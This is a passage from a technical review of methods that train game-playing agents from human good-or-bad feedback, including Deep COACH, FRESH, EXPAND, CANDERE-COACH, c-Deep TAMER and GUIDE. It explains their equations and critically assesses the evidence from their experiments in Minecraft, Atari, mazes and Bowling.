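The first, as in Deep TAMER, was a frozen encoder, which they trained on 10,000 images from random play. The encoder reduced each 84-by-84-pixel colour image from 21,168 numbers to 100. A small network with at most 30 hidden units then turned these 100 numbers into action probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of the task, where available, could replace this encoder training and give the agent a better starting policy.

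Deep COACH also adds a replay buffer that stores short windows of behaviour. The agent lists its steps as it acts. When the trainer gives a signal, the agent stores up to the last ten steps on the list as a window, together with the signal, and starts a new list. Each step therefore belongs to at most one window, unlike in Deep TAMER. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the agent matches each signal to the state and action one step earlier.

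Within a window, an eligibility trace spreads the signal over the steps. This is a fading sum of gradients, which the agent updates at each step in the window by the rule

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

with λ = 0.35. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.35, the one before that 0.35² = 0.1225, and so on. The ten weights add up to 1.538, and the last three add up to 1.4725, or 96 per cent of the total. The ten-step limit therefore makes almost no difference, and a signal is mostly about the last one or two actions. By comparison, the original COACH robot acted about 30 times a second and normally used λ = 0.95, so the last three steps carried only about 14 per cent of the weight.

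### Learning from old signals

Replay causes a problem for the policy gradient, which is an average over the actions that the current policy would take. The buffer contains actions from older policies, which favoured different ones. Deep COACH corrects for this with a probability ratio:

e ← λe + (π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)) ∇log π_now(a|s)

If the agent took an action with probability 0.6 and would now take it with probability 0.3, the stored step counts half as much.

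The correction comes from Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, but Deep COACH departs from their method in two ways. First, Deep COACH weights each step only by its own ratio, whereas in their trace the ratio at each step multiplies the whole sum so far, so earlier steps are weighted by the product of several ratios. Second, Deep COACH always takes the most probable action (greedy choice), whereas their proof requires the agent to choose actions at random, with at least some minimum probability for every action. The probability Deep COACH records for the action it took is therefore not the true chance of taking it, which was 1.

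Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that greedy choice breaks the theory. They chose it because a trainer can't easily judge an agent that keeps switching between actions at random, and they argue that the ratio still changes the policy in roughly the right way. They also write that COACH chose actions greedily, but the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published samples them at random. Greedy choice also keeps any single old step from dominating an update. The most probable of three actions always has a probability of at least one third, so the ratio can never exceed 3.

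The ratio corrects for changes in the agent's behaviour, but not for changes in what the trainer would say about it. Arumugam and colleagues set no limit on the size of the buffer, so outdated praise stays in it, as it does in Deep TAMER's. Deep COACH therefore learns mostly from feedback about earlier policies, even though it is based on the idea that feedback applies to the current one. The original COACH didn't have this problem because it used each signal when it arrived.

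Greedy choice also makes it harder to interpret signals as advantages. Suppose the agent's policy gives the three actions in the earlier example nearly equal probabilities, with the middle one slightly ahead. The policy's average value is about 5, so the middle action, worth 6, has a positive advantage and should earn praise. But the trainer sees the agent take this mediocre action every time, and she will probably criticise it if she wants the best one. Her criticism is more useful than praise would be, because it makes the agent try something else.

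Deep COACH may therefore work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests: trainers mark actions as right or wrong, and the agent does more of what they mark as right. Shah and colleagues' proof that E-COACH converges with such labels gives this explanation some support, although it doesn't cover replay or greedy choice.

### Keeping the policy undecided

The last addition is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

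H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The policy's entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Deep COACH adds 1.5 times the gradient of the entropy to every update, which pushes the probabilities closer together. Arumugam and colleagues wanted the trainer to see her feedback take effect quickly, because people give up on an agent that doesn't seem to respond. They also wanted to keep a few mistaken signals from committing the agent to bad behaviour.

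A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the agent has a separate preference number for each of three actions, and turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If the trainer criticises the top action, the update lowers its preference by α(1 − π_top) and raises each of the others by α times its own probability. With α = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, this is how many such updates it takes before another action comes out on top:

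| Starting probabilities | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 2 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 15 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | About 355 |

In the first row, the preference for the top action exceeds the others by only 0.118. The first update reduces this gap by 0.096, and the second reverses it. In the last row, the gap is 4.6 and the first update reduces it by 0.003, because the gradient is very small when the agent is nearly certain.

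Without an entropy bonus, repeated praise pushes an action's probability towards 1, where criticism has hardly any effect. With a bonus of 1.5, the probability stops rising when the bonus's pull towards equal probabilities balances the praise. In this example, that happens at about 0.60 if every update contains praise for the same action and all the probability ratios are 1. The agent still takes the praised action every time because it chooses greedily, but 15 critical updates are now enough to make it switch to another action.

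The bonus and greedy action selection therefore depend on each other. An agent that sampled its actions from such an even policy would take the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, even after constant praise. Without the bonus, a greedy agent could get stuck on one action.

The complete method runs through these steps:

1. The encoder reduces the current image to 100 numbers, the policy network computes the action probabilities, and the agent takes the most probable action.
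2. The agent adds the state, the action and its probability to the current window.
3. If the trainer has given a signal, the agent stores the window with it and starts a new one.
4. It draws 16 windows at random from the buffer, computes the trace for each, multiplies each trace by its signal and averages the results.
5. It adds the entropy term for the current state and updates the policy network.

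The agent updates its policy at every time step, even when the trainer gives no feedback. Over 500 steps it draws about 8,000 windows, so with fewer than 100 signals it uses each signal more than 80 times on average.

### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The agent saw a room with a ten-by-ten floor and a gold block in the centre. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and each action continued until it chose another. Two of the paper's authors acted as trainers, and the results combine their data.

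In goal navigation, the agent started at a random place and had to reach the gold block. The experimenters recorded a score that the agent never saw: 200 points for reaching the block, minus 1 point per step. An episode ended with a score of −200 if the agent hadn't reached the block after 200 steps. The experimenters ran five trials.

In perimeter patrol, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The experimenters measured its distance from the centre, which should stay fairly steady, and its angle around the centre, which should rise and reset in a regular sawtooth pattern. They ran this task three times, for 500 steps each.

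They compared Deep COACH with two other methods, both of which used the same frozen encoder:

- Linear COACH applied the original algorithm to the encoder's 100 numbers.
- Deep TAMER used the same network as Deep COACH except for its last step, which in Deep COACH turns the outputs into probabilities. Its credit window ran from 0.2 to 2 seconds before the signal.

| Method | Goal navigation | Perimeter patrol |
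|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Walked around the room, with occasional lapses |
| Deep TAMER | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Walked around more slowly, with frequent stops |
| Linear COACH | Failed to reach the block in some episodes | Showed no regular pattern |

Deep COACH learned satisfactory behaviour in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Most of these were criticism early in training, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy, but it is weak evidence. Trainers who mostly criticise mistakes will give less feedback as the agent makes fewer of them, even if their standards never change. Feedback to Deep TAMER also declined.

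The failure of linear COACH is more informative because its linear policy used the encoder's output, which no linear baseline in the Bowling study did. Arumugam and colleagues noticed that the policy sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change it, as in the last row of the table above. However, linear COACH also lacked the replay buffer and the entropy bonus. A linear policy with an entropy bonus might have avoided this problem, but nobody tested one.

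### Deep COACH against Deep TAMER

Deep COACH and Deep TAMER did about equally well at goal navigation once they had learned it. The main difference was early in training, when Deep TAMER needed many feedback signals before its behaviour changed at all. In perimeter patrol, Deep COACH was clearly better.

Deep TAMER sometimes got stuck turning left and right repeatedly. Arumugam and colleagues blame its overlapping credit windows. Suppose the trainer criticises a left turn and then a right turn. If both turns happened within two seconds before the second criticism, that criticism lowers the predicted feedback for both, although she meant only the right turn. Praise for a correct turn can likewise raise the prediction for the wrong turn just before it. The two predictions stay close, and small updates keep switching the agent between the turns. Deep COACH avoids much of this because its windows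 don't overlap and it gives the latest action most of the weight.

Both methods also forgot what they had learned. Late in training, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to a few harmful updates from the replay buffer. It almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some trials, Deep TAMER forgot and never recovered. Deep COACH's entropy bonus may explain the difference, since it keeps a bad batch of updates from changing the policy too much for later updates to reverse. Deep TAMER also has a replay buffer, and the experiment doesn't show why it could not recover.

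Deep COACH also updated its network far more often than Deep TAMER in this comparison. It updated at every step, or about 500 times in a patrol run. Deep TAMER updated from its buffer once every ten steps, or about 50 times, plus once for each new signal. The same interval had given the Bowling agent about 1,800 buffer updates, because it took far more steps than the Minecraft agent in about the same time. Having so few updates could explain much of Deep TAMER's slow start in Minecraft, and updating it at every step would have been a fairer test.

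Comparing the numbers of signals doesn't settle the question either. Warnell and colleagues report that trainers typically gave 1,000 signals per session, at least ten times as many as Deep COACH needed, but for a different task and over many more steps. If a Minecraft trainer gave close to 100 signals in 500 steps, that was one every five steps, compared with one every 25 in Bowling. The comparison within Minecraft is better evidence, because the same two people trained both agents.

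### How far the evidence goes

Those two people knew which method they were training and had developed one of the two methods themselves. They did a warm-up run before each reported run and chose all the settings by what they call "prolonged but informal tuning". They left several hours between trials to reduce bias, but an expert who knows how Deep COACH assigns credit can still time her signals to suit it, perhaps without realising. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they wanted to show what the method could do, not that most users would succeed with it. With only three to five runs per task, the results can show that Deep COACH is capable of learning these behaviours, but they are a poor basis for ranking it against Deep TAMER.

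The experiments also can't show which of the additions matter, because Arumugam and colleagues never removed any of them individually. They call the additions critical for learning from images. The behaviour of linear COACH suggests that the entropy bonus may well be critical, but the probability ratio could have almost no effect, especially since choosing actions greedily violates its assumptions.

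They didn't run an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent either. They argue that one would fail at perimeter patrol because, if it got a reward at each corner, it would stay in one corner and keep collecting. That is true of the reward they describe, but a reward for moving clockwise around the centre would avoid the problem. In goal navigation, the experimenters already recorded a suitable reward at every step, so they could have trained a DQN agent on it. It would probably have needed many more steps than Deep COACH, but how many more is unknown. Poole and Lee see a similar gap in the evidence for the original COACH, which nobody had compared with versions of TAMER that also use the environment reward.

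The agent's speed is uncertain, because Arumugam and colleagues write that they slowed Minecraft to four actions a second but elsewhere give the length of a time step as just over a second. At four actions a second, a session of 10 to 15 minutes would contain 2,400 to 3,600 steps, but they report that training took hundreds of steps, which fits the slower speed much better. Perhaps the game's internal clock ticked four times a second and each action lasted several ticks. The difference also affects Deep TAMER, because its credit window would cover about seven steps at the faster speed and fewer than two at the slower one.

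Both trainers knew exactly what they wanted the agent to do, so they probably gave few wrong signals. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, tested Deep COACH with scripted teachers and found that wrong signals hurt its performance badly when feedback was limited.

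## Getting more from each signal in image-based games, 2020 to 2024

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH had to learn from roughly a hundred to a thousand key presses, and they treated every press as correct. Three later methods tried to get more from the same kind of good-or-bad judgements. FRESH and EXPAND combine them with the game's score, and CANDERE-COACH tries to remove the mistaken ones. In the original setting a person watches the agent live, but in FRESH and EXPAND people judged recordings, and in the CANDERE-COACH experiments a program gave all the feedback.

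### FRESH: predicting approval in unseen states

In *FRESH* (Feedback-based REward SHaping), Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) trained a model of the person's feedback and used its predictions as an extra reward for a DQN agent. The agent could therefore keep learning from the score without its trainer. Bahrpeyma's survey describes FRESH as adding to the environment reward and Deep TAMER as replacing it.

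In FRESH, the trainer watches recorded play, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions as good or bad. She can also mark a state as good or bad, meaning that it is promising or unpromising whatever the agent does next. She can say that she can't tell, or skip the rest of a recording. Because each mark belongs to a particular state, FRESH needs no credit window, and a judgement about a throw is no longer spread over 76 frames.

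A feedback network learns from the marks. For each state s, it gives every action a probability f(a) of being the best one. Its loss for a marked action is

−log f(a) if the mark is good, and −log(1 − f(a)) if it is bad.

The action probabilities add up to 1, so criticising one action raises the probabilities of the others. This helps because the trainers gave only about one good mark for every five bad ones.

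The network will also produce an answer for a screen unlike any it has learned from, and that answer may be worthless. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave it ten separate output sections, called heads, for actions and ten for states. All the heads share the same convolutional layers, but each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random selection of the marks. On familiar screens they should mostly agree. FRESH averages their predictions and ignores the result if they disagree too much. The agent's reward is then

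r = r_e + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s

where r_e is the environment reward. The term r_a is 1 if the agent took the action that the network considers best and the heads agree closely enough, and 0 otherwise. The term r_s is 1 if the agent reached a state that the network confidently predicts is good.

The test of agreement on actions oddly depends on how the actions are numbered, because it requires the standard deviation of the heads' choices to be below 1. If the four Bowling actions are numbered 1 to 4 in the order do nothing, up, down and bowl, an even split between "do nothing" and "up" has a standard deviation of 0.53 and passes. An even split between "do nothing" and "bowl" has a standard deviation of 1.58 and fails, though the heads disagree just as much. About 97 per cent of predictions passed the test, so it can't have had much effect. Averaging over several heads seems to have mattered more.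 With a single head, the agent scored below the professional tester on average and its results varied widely.

The extra reward is also large compared with the game's own. FRESH clips the game's rewards as DQN does, so five approved actions are worth as much as a strike. A game of Bowling lasts about 2,000 actions, which could earn 400 points of predicted approval, compared with about 20 from the score. An agent may therefore learn to collect approval instead of finishing the task. Xiao and colleagues noticed that agents could get stuck in this way early in training, and they added a penalty for steps when the screen hardly changed. For later work, they suggest potential-based shaping as a more principled remedy. It rewards the change in a state's estimated quality, so an agent gains nothing overall by leaving a state and returning to it.

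FRESH averaged 187 on Bowling over five runs, 21 per cent above the professional tester. On Skiing, where the player steers downhill through gates and learns only at the end how many were missed, it averaged −4,400, about the same as the tester. Skiing scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Xiao and colleagues compared these results with published scores for Double DQN, Rainbow and IMPALA, a method that trains on many games in parallel. Double DQN scored highest of the three on Bowling, at 70.5. These baselines were weak even then, since R2D2 and MuZero had already passed 200 on Bowling.

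Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average on Bowling at around 180, about seven points below that of FRESH, which also used the game score and had much more practice. They didn't run Deep TAMER themselves, and a gap that small between different trainers and set-ups is weak evidence that the additions helped. Skiing is better evidence for combining human feedback with the game score. There the full FRESH agent beat one that simply took the action the feedback network rated highest, so the practice added something that the trainer's feedback alone did not.

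The paper refers to "a human operator" and doesn't report how many people gave feedback. Before the agent began to learn, the operator gave 500 marks on random play for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. At the rate of Deep TAMER's trainers, 5,000 marks would take about an hour and three quarters. The operator gave more marks after every 30 games. In a later test that reused the recorded marks to train new agents, marks on actions alone worked nearly as well as marks on both actions and states, but marks on states alone were not enough.

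FRESH trains both its feedback network and its DQN from the screen throughout, with no frozen encoder, so the feedback can shape which image features they learn. However, the agent needs long practice in a simulator, and the person has to return repeatedly during that practice to give feedback.

### EXPAND: marking what matters in the picture

An agent that gets a bad mark still has to work out what it overlooked. In Pong, the trainer may be reacting to a ball of a few pixels, but the network needs many examples to learn that the ball matters. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Guan, Verma and colleagues asked the trainer to point to the relevant objects as well as give marks. Their method, EXPAND (EXPlanation AugmeNted feeDback), appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

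One of their test games, Pixel-Taxi, shows how it works. A grey square is the taxi, a black square is the destination, and coloured dots are passengers, who start in different places each time. The agent earns a reward only if it delivers the red passenger. Suppose the taxi moves left towards that passenger.

1. The trainer marks the move as good and draws boxes around the taxi, the red passenger and the destination.
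2. A program makes five copies of the screen in which everything outside the boxes is blurred to a different degree.
3. Each copy gets the same label as the original: moving left was good.
4. The network trains on all six versions. It also gets a penalty if its action values for a blurred copy differ from those for the original.

A network that had been following the blue passenger would give different values once she became a smudge, and the penalty would push it to stop relying on her. (The printed formula blurs the inside of the boxes instead of the outside, but the text and pictures make the intention clear.)

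EXPAND has no separate model of the trainer. The signals change the action values of a DQN directly, alongside its usual training on the environment reward. If the trainer marks action a as good, the loss is the gap between the highest action value and Q(s,a), which is zero when a is already the agent's first choice. If she marks the first choice as bad, the loss is

Q(s,a) − (Q(s,b) − 0.05)

where b is the second-best action. For example, if the values are 0.55 for right and 0.50 for left, praise for left has a loss of 0.05, and criticism of right has a loss of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Either mark pushes the agent towards going left.

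Unlike Deep COACH, this method treats feedback as a judgement of the action itself, regardless of the agent's current policy. Old signals in the replay buffer therefore remain valid as long as the trainer's standards don't change.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi and four Atari games: Pong, Asterix, the driving game Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the main experiments, a trained agent supplied the good and bad marks, and hand-written code drew the boxes. They compared EXPAND both with a version that used no boxes and with DQN-TAMER, which this time learned from images.

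In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35 per cent fewer time steps. In Enduro, it reached a steady score above 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER took 120,000. Because the agent asked for feedback at fixed intervals, Guan and colleagues infer that it needed about a third less feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND beat DQN-TAMER but only matched the version without boxes.

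The gain came from using the boxes to choose which parts of the screen to blur. Blurring the whole screen or cropping it at random didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse. Guan and colleagues also tried using the boxes another way, by training the network's attention map to match them, but that agent failed in all five games.

The test with people was much smaller. Three graduate students trained agents on Enduro, with up to 30 minutes of annotation per agent and three runs of each method. An object detector had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the students mostly had to remove irrelevant boxes. The agents trained with boxes did better, although they received fewer signals on average (2,026, compared with 2,405 without boxes). Both averages exceed one signal a second, and they probably count frames instead of key presses, because each press applied to a stretch of recent frames,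 up to two seconds back, as in Deep TAMER. The result suggests that boxes take little effort to add when software can find the objects, but it can't establish a saving of a third for human trainers in general.

EXPAND removes one of Deep TAMER's most serious limits. Its whole network trains throughout, and a trainer can direct it to a small ball that an autoencoder might have lost. However, she now has to know which objects matter. If she forgets to box the destination, the blurred copies train the agent to ignore it. The method also needs an environment reward and a way to pause the game, and its 80,000-step run is more than four times as long as a Deep TAMER session.

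### CANDERE-COACH: filtering out wrong signals

FRESH rejects uncertain predictions, but neither FRESH nor EXPAND checks whether the trainer pressed the right key. Li and colleagues, who had shown how much incorrect signals hurt Deep COACH, added a filter to the algorithm. A small classifier network predicts whether the trainer would call an action good or bad, and the filter treats signals that contradict a confident prediction as suspect.

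The filter relies on the way neural networks usually learn. They pick up consistent patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so early in training a wrong label tends to have a large loss. If the classifier gives an action a 90 per cent chance of being good, a good signal has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and a bad signal has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. With 30 per cent of signals wrong, each update goes as follows:

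1. The agent draws 256 stored signals at random and computes the classifier's loss for each.
2. It keeps the 70 per cent with the smallest losses, or 179 signals.
3. It takes the 46 with the largest losses and reverses them, turning good into bad and bad into good.
4. It discards the 31 in between.
5. It updates the policy with the 225 kept or reversed signals, as in Deep COACH, and trains the classifier on them too.

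The last step matters because the agent keeps reaching new states. In one test on Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a fixed classifier became less accurate over time. When the classifier continued to learn, the share of correct signals among those it kept rose to about 95 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on Door Key, where it finds a key and opens a door. The teacher was a program that had already learned each task. It approved an action only if it would have chosen the same one, and the experimenters reversed a fixed share of its signals at random.

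With 30 per cent of the signals wrong, CANDERE-COACH beat Deep COACH on all three tasks and landed the spacecraft successfully. At 40 per cent it was still the best method, but it was unstable on Cart Pole and its average score on Lunar Lander stayed below the threshold for a successful landing. The paper's claim that the agent can learn with up to 40 per cent wrong signals is therefore true in a limited sense, and 30 per cent is a safer figure. The filter is most useful when feedback is scarce. With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH eventually learned Cart Pole even at 40 per cent, because the correct signals outnumbered the wrong ones.

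The classifier needs a starter set, which was free of errors and covered 20 to 35 states in Cart Pole, 12 in Door Key and 150 in Lunar Lander. For each state, the teacher program supplied the best action and the experimenters labelled every other action as bad. To build even this small set, a person would have to know what the agent should do, not just recognise whether it did well. A starter set with errors still worked if no more than 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

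The filter also needs an estimate of how many signals are wrong. In *CANOR COACH*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, Li (2024) tried to get this estimate from contradictions, such as praise and criticism of the same action in nearly identical states.

| Actual share of wrong signals | Estimate from 500 signals | Estimate from 5,000 signals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 20% | 15% | 24% |
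| 30% | 22% | 32% |
| 40% | 28% | 38% |

The method's estimates of the share of incorrect signals are good enough to use with 5,000 signals, but collecting that many at the rate of Deep TAMER's trainers would take about seven sessions. With 500 signals, the method could estimate that 28 per cent are incorrect when the true figure is 40 per cent. It would then keep 72 of every 100 signals when only 60 were correct, so at least 12 of those it kept would be wrong even if it had ranked them perfectly.

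More fundamentally, the filter assumes that each action in each state has one correct label that never changes, whereas Deep COACH assumes that the label can change. If a trainer's standards rose, the classifier would classify her as unreliable and might turn her later criticism into praise. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the scripted teacher never changed its standards.

Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because people err more when two actions look alike or when the important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated such errors in a related setting, where a teacher compares two clips. In most of their tests, a leading noise filter did worse than a method with no filter. CANDERE-COACH uses a different filter, but both filters treat labels as suspect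 when they disagree with a model's predictions, and a model can easily learn errors that follow a pattern. *Pref-guide* (Ji and Chen, 2025) instead deals with inconsistent signals by turning them into comparisons.

CANDERE-COACH adds little evidence about learning from images. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the agent receives short lists of numbers, and only Door Key uses images. Even there, the agent used an encoder that the teacher program had trained while learning to solve the task. This encoder reduced each image to five numbers and seems to have stayed fixed afterwards. Deep TAMER's encoder had no knowledge of the task built in, and a human trainer has no task-trained encoder to give the agent.

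## Tests with fifty untrained trainers, 2024 and 2025

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents in Bowling, three graduate students trained EXPAND, and two of Deep COACH's own developers trained it in Minecraft. With so few trainers, a method can look good because they happen to be skilled or know how the algorithm works. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) at Duke University therefore recruited fifty adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms, and paid them $20 per session. In *CREW*, they call this the largest study so far of people training an AI in real time. The museum study of TAMER had eleven times as many trainers, but fifty was far more than usual for agents that learn from images.

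The team first used the recruits to test a modernised Deep TAMER, and then to test GUIDE, a new method it developed with Nicholas Waytowich, one of Deep TAMER's original authors. A third paper, on a method called Pref-GUIDE, reused the GUIDE recordings and involved no new trainers. The evidence therefore comes from one laboratory and the same three games.

### CREW and its three games

CREW is open-source software that connects people to learning agents over a network. A server runs the game and the learning algorithm while the trainer watches on her own computer. She can press buttons for good and bad, give a continuous rating with the mouse, or take control of the agent. Several sessions can run at once, so the team tested all fifty people within a week.

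Each recruit spent about ten minutes on cognitive tests and about half an hour training agents in three games, with an instruction video before each one:

- In Bowling, the agent rolls a ball ten times per game and scores one point for each pin it knocks down.
- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze for a chest. The map starts out dark and fills in as the agent explores. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the chest.
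- In Hide-and-Seek, it must catch another character, which follows a fixed program and runs away when it sees the agent. The rewards are the same as in Find Treasure.

Attempts at the two maze games end after 15 seconds. Ten consecutive ratings in the recordings span five seconds, so the agent appears to make about two decisions a second, or 30 per attempt. In the mazes, each decision is a pair of coordinates for the next place to go, and a separate planning program moves the agent there. This is much easier for both the learning algorithm and the trainer than steering with buttons twenty times a second.

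### Deep TAMER rebuilt for continuous actions

The original Deep TAMER chooses from a short list of actions by comparing its predictions for each one, so it can't choose coordinates. The Duke team's version, c-Deep TAMER, solves this with two networks. The actor, A(s), proposes an action for the current state. The critic is the human reward model Ĥ(s,a), which now takes the action as an input.

The critic learns from the trainer's signals, much as before. The actor then changes its parameters θ in the direction that most increases the critic's prediction for its own proposal:

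∇_θ Ĥ(s, A(s)) = ∇_θ A(s) · ∇_a Ĥ(s,a), with a = A(s)

The last factor shows how the predicted signal would change if the action were slightly different. If the critic predicts that the trainer would prefer a ball released a little higher up the lane, the actor moves its release point up. The agent also adds a small random number to each action, so it tries variations that the actor did not output.

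Much else changed as well:

| | Deep TAMER | c-Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Four buttons | Two or three continuous numbers |
| Exploration | None built in | Random noise on every action |
| Image encoder | Pretrained as an autoencoder, then frozen | Three convolutional layers, with no autoencoder stage |
| Input | Two screens of 160 × 160 pixels | One screen (Bowling) or three (mazes) of 100 × 100 pixels, shifted at random |
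| Credit window | 0.2 to 4 seconds | The same in Bowling, 0.2 to 1 second in the mazes |
| Trainers' preparation | Two games and ten minutes of practice | Instruction videos |
| Feedback time | 15 minutes | 5 minutes in Bowling, 10 in each maze game |

The agent still learns only from the trainer's signals, not from the score, and it keeps the feedback replay buffer and both kinds of update. The experiments therefore retest the basic idea of Deep TAMER, but not the frozen encoder. Delay is also less of a problem in these experiments, because at two decisions a second, a window of 0.8 seconds covers only about two steps, compared with 76 in the original Bowling study.

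Zhang and colleagues compared c-Deep TAMER with two standard methods that learn from the environment reward alone, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). DDPG has an actor and a critic, as c-Deep TAMER does, but its critic estimates the long-run environment reward. c-Deep TAMER is in effect DDPG with the trainer's signal as the reward and a discount factor of zero. SAC is related to DDPG but also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

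They reported results for all fifty trainers and for the fifteen with the best cognitive test scores. With those fifteen, c-Deep TAMER beat the score-only methods by about 10 points in Bowling, or one pin per roll. It learned faster than those methods in Find Treasure and about equally well in Hide-and-Seek. The overall pattern was similar with all fifty trainers, but the agents did worse, especially in Find Treasure.

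The Bowling result may be partly due to the number of updates. The c-Deep TAMER agents updated their networks about 1,358 times on average in that game, while DDPG and SAC updated theirs 600 times. In Find Treasure the counts were close, at 1,115 and 1,200, so c-Deep TAMER's faster learning there is better evidence that the trainers helped.

### GUIDE: a rating for every step

GUIDE, the method Zhang and colleagues introduced later in 2024, replaces the two buttons with an on-screen window. The trainer hovers her mouse over it, and the mouse's position gives a rating between −1 and 1. She can express mild approval without deciding how often to press a key. A ten-minute session yields about 1,200 ratings.

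While she is watching, GUIDE works as follows:

1. The agent observes the image and acts.
2. The system reads the trainer's current rating and assigns it to an earlier step, two seconds back in Bowling and one second back in the mazes.
3. It adds the rating to the environment reward for that step.
4. DDPG learns from the total.
5. Another network learns to predict the trainer's ratings from the state and the action.

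When the session ends, the predictions of the network in step 5 replace the ratings, and the agent keeps training. To keep this network from memorising the session, GUIDE sets aside one in five stretches of play and stops training the network when its predictions for those stretches get worse.

The fixed delay is simpler than a credit window. A rating at 10 seconds in Find Treasure applies only to what the agent was doing at 9 seconds, not to the steps around it. But the delay will be wrong for anyone who reacts much faster or slower than the researchers, who chose the delays by testing themselves. Continuous ratings also make it hard for a trainer to give no feedback. If she looks away and leaves the mouse in the window, the system will presumably keep recording her last rating after she has stopped judging the agent.

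Knox and Stone had found adding ratings to the reward less effective than using a model of the trainer to choose actions, as DQN-TAMER does. As in FRESH, the agent may also learn to collect approval instead of finishing the task, but the rewards in the mazes limit this danger. The agent loses 1 point per step and the highest rating is 1, so an agent that wanders for all 30 steps under constant praise gets 0, while one that reaches the chest still gets its 10 points. In a task without a penalty for time, the same ratings could give a wandering agent a positive total.

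### Results by game

Zhang and colleagues tested each saved agent on one game of Bowling, or on 100 attempts at each maze game in mazes it had not trained on.

| Game | GUIDE compared with DDPG | GUIDE compared with c-Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Slightly better | About the same |
| Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek | Up to 30 points higher | Up to 50 points higher with the top fifteen trainers, up to 40 with all fifty |

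The maze figures are differences in success rate. The GUIDE paper gives the 30 and the 50 in "percent" and the 40 in "points", but all three are probably percentage points. A lead of 40 points means that c-Deep TAMER succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, so GUIDE's relative lead was at least two thirds. If the 50 were a relative figure, GUIDE's relative lead would be smaller with the top trainers than with all trainers, which is possible but would be an odd result to highlight.

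The lead over DDPG is the more important result because both agents used the same learning algorithm and environment reward. GUIDE also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. This is good evidence that untrained people can speed up learning in these mazes. The 30-point figure seems to be for the top fifteen trainers, and for the full group the paper reports only "a large margin" over DDPG.

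The trainers seem to have helped mainly with exploration. In Find Treasure, Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly agents uncovered the map. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents were exploring more efficiently than DDPG agents. The difference shrank later in training, until both explored about equally well.

GUIDE's lead over c-Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because the two differ in four ways that the experiment doesn't test separately. GUIDE uses the environment reward, considers future rewards, gets continuous ratings and assigns each rating to a single step, while c-Deep TAMER does none of these. A comparison with DDPG using good and bad buttons would have shown whether the mouse window matters. The museum researchers' work on Super Mario gives some reason to think it does, since agents there recovered better when they learned from signals of varying strength.

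The two papers also seem to disagree about c-Deep TAMER. In the CREW paper, it at least matched DDPG. But if GUIDE was 50 points ahead of c-Deep TAMER in some maze and never more than 30 ahead of DDPG, then DDPG must have done better than c-Deep TAMER in that maze. This may be because CREW's comparison covers the feedback session, while GUIDE's continues for another ten minutes. In that time DDPG can keep learning from the score, but c-Deep TAMER gets no new signals.

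### Why Bowling was easy this time

In the 2018 study, agents that learned only from the score made no progress in fifteen minutes of Bowling. In the CREW version, DDPG did about as well as the agents with trainers, most likely because the game had changed.

In CREW, one action consists of three numbers: where to release the ball, how far it rolls before it turns, and which way it turns. These determine the whole roll, and the agent then gets a point for each pin knocked down. The agent no longer has to learn which of dozens of button presses earned the points.

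As in the Atari version, an agent can do well by repeating one good roll, but here it only has to find three numbers and hardly needs the screen image. Randomly varying the current numbers will sometimes knock down more pins, and DDPG can learn from that directly. A trainer who presses "good" when many pins fall adds little information, because the score already includes the number of pins.

Equal results in this game therefore neither contradict nor replicate Deep TAMER's original success. The scores are not comparable because a perfect game is worth 100 points here and 270 in the Atari version. The contrast suggests that the trainers' large advantage in 2018 depended on how the game divided a throw into actions. Someone who could redesign the actions in this way might not need a trainer.

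The sources also differ on how long people trained the Bowling agent. The GUIDE paper describes ten minutes of feedback and makes no exception for Bowling, but the CREW paper gives five minutes. Five is probably correct, because Ji and Chen, who worked with the GUIDE recordings, give the same figure.

### Cognitive tests and training skill

With fifty trainers, the researchers could ask why some people trained better agents than others. Before training, each person took six short tests with six trials each:

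- Eye alignment: move a ball level with a target.
- Reflexes: click when the screen turns from yellow to green.
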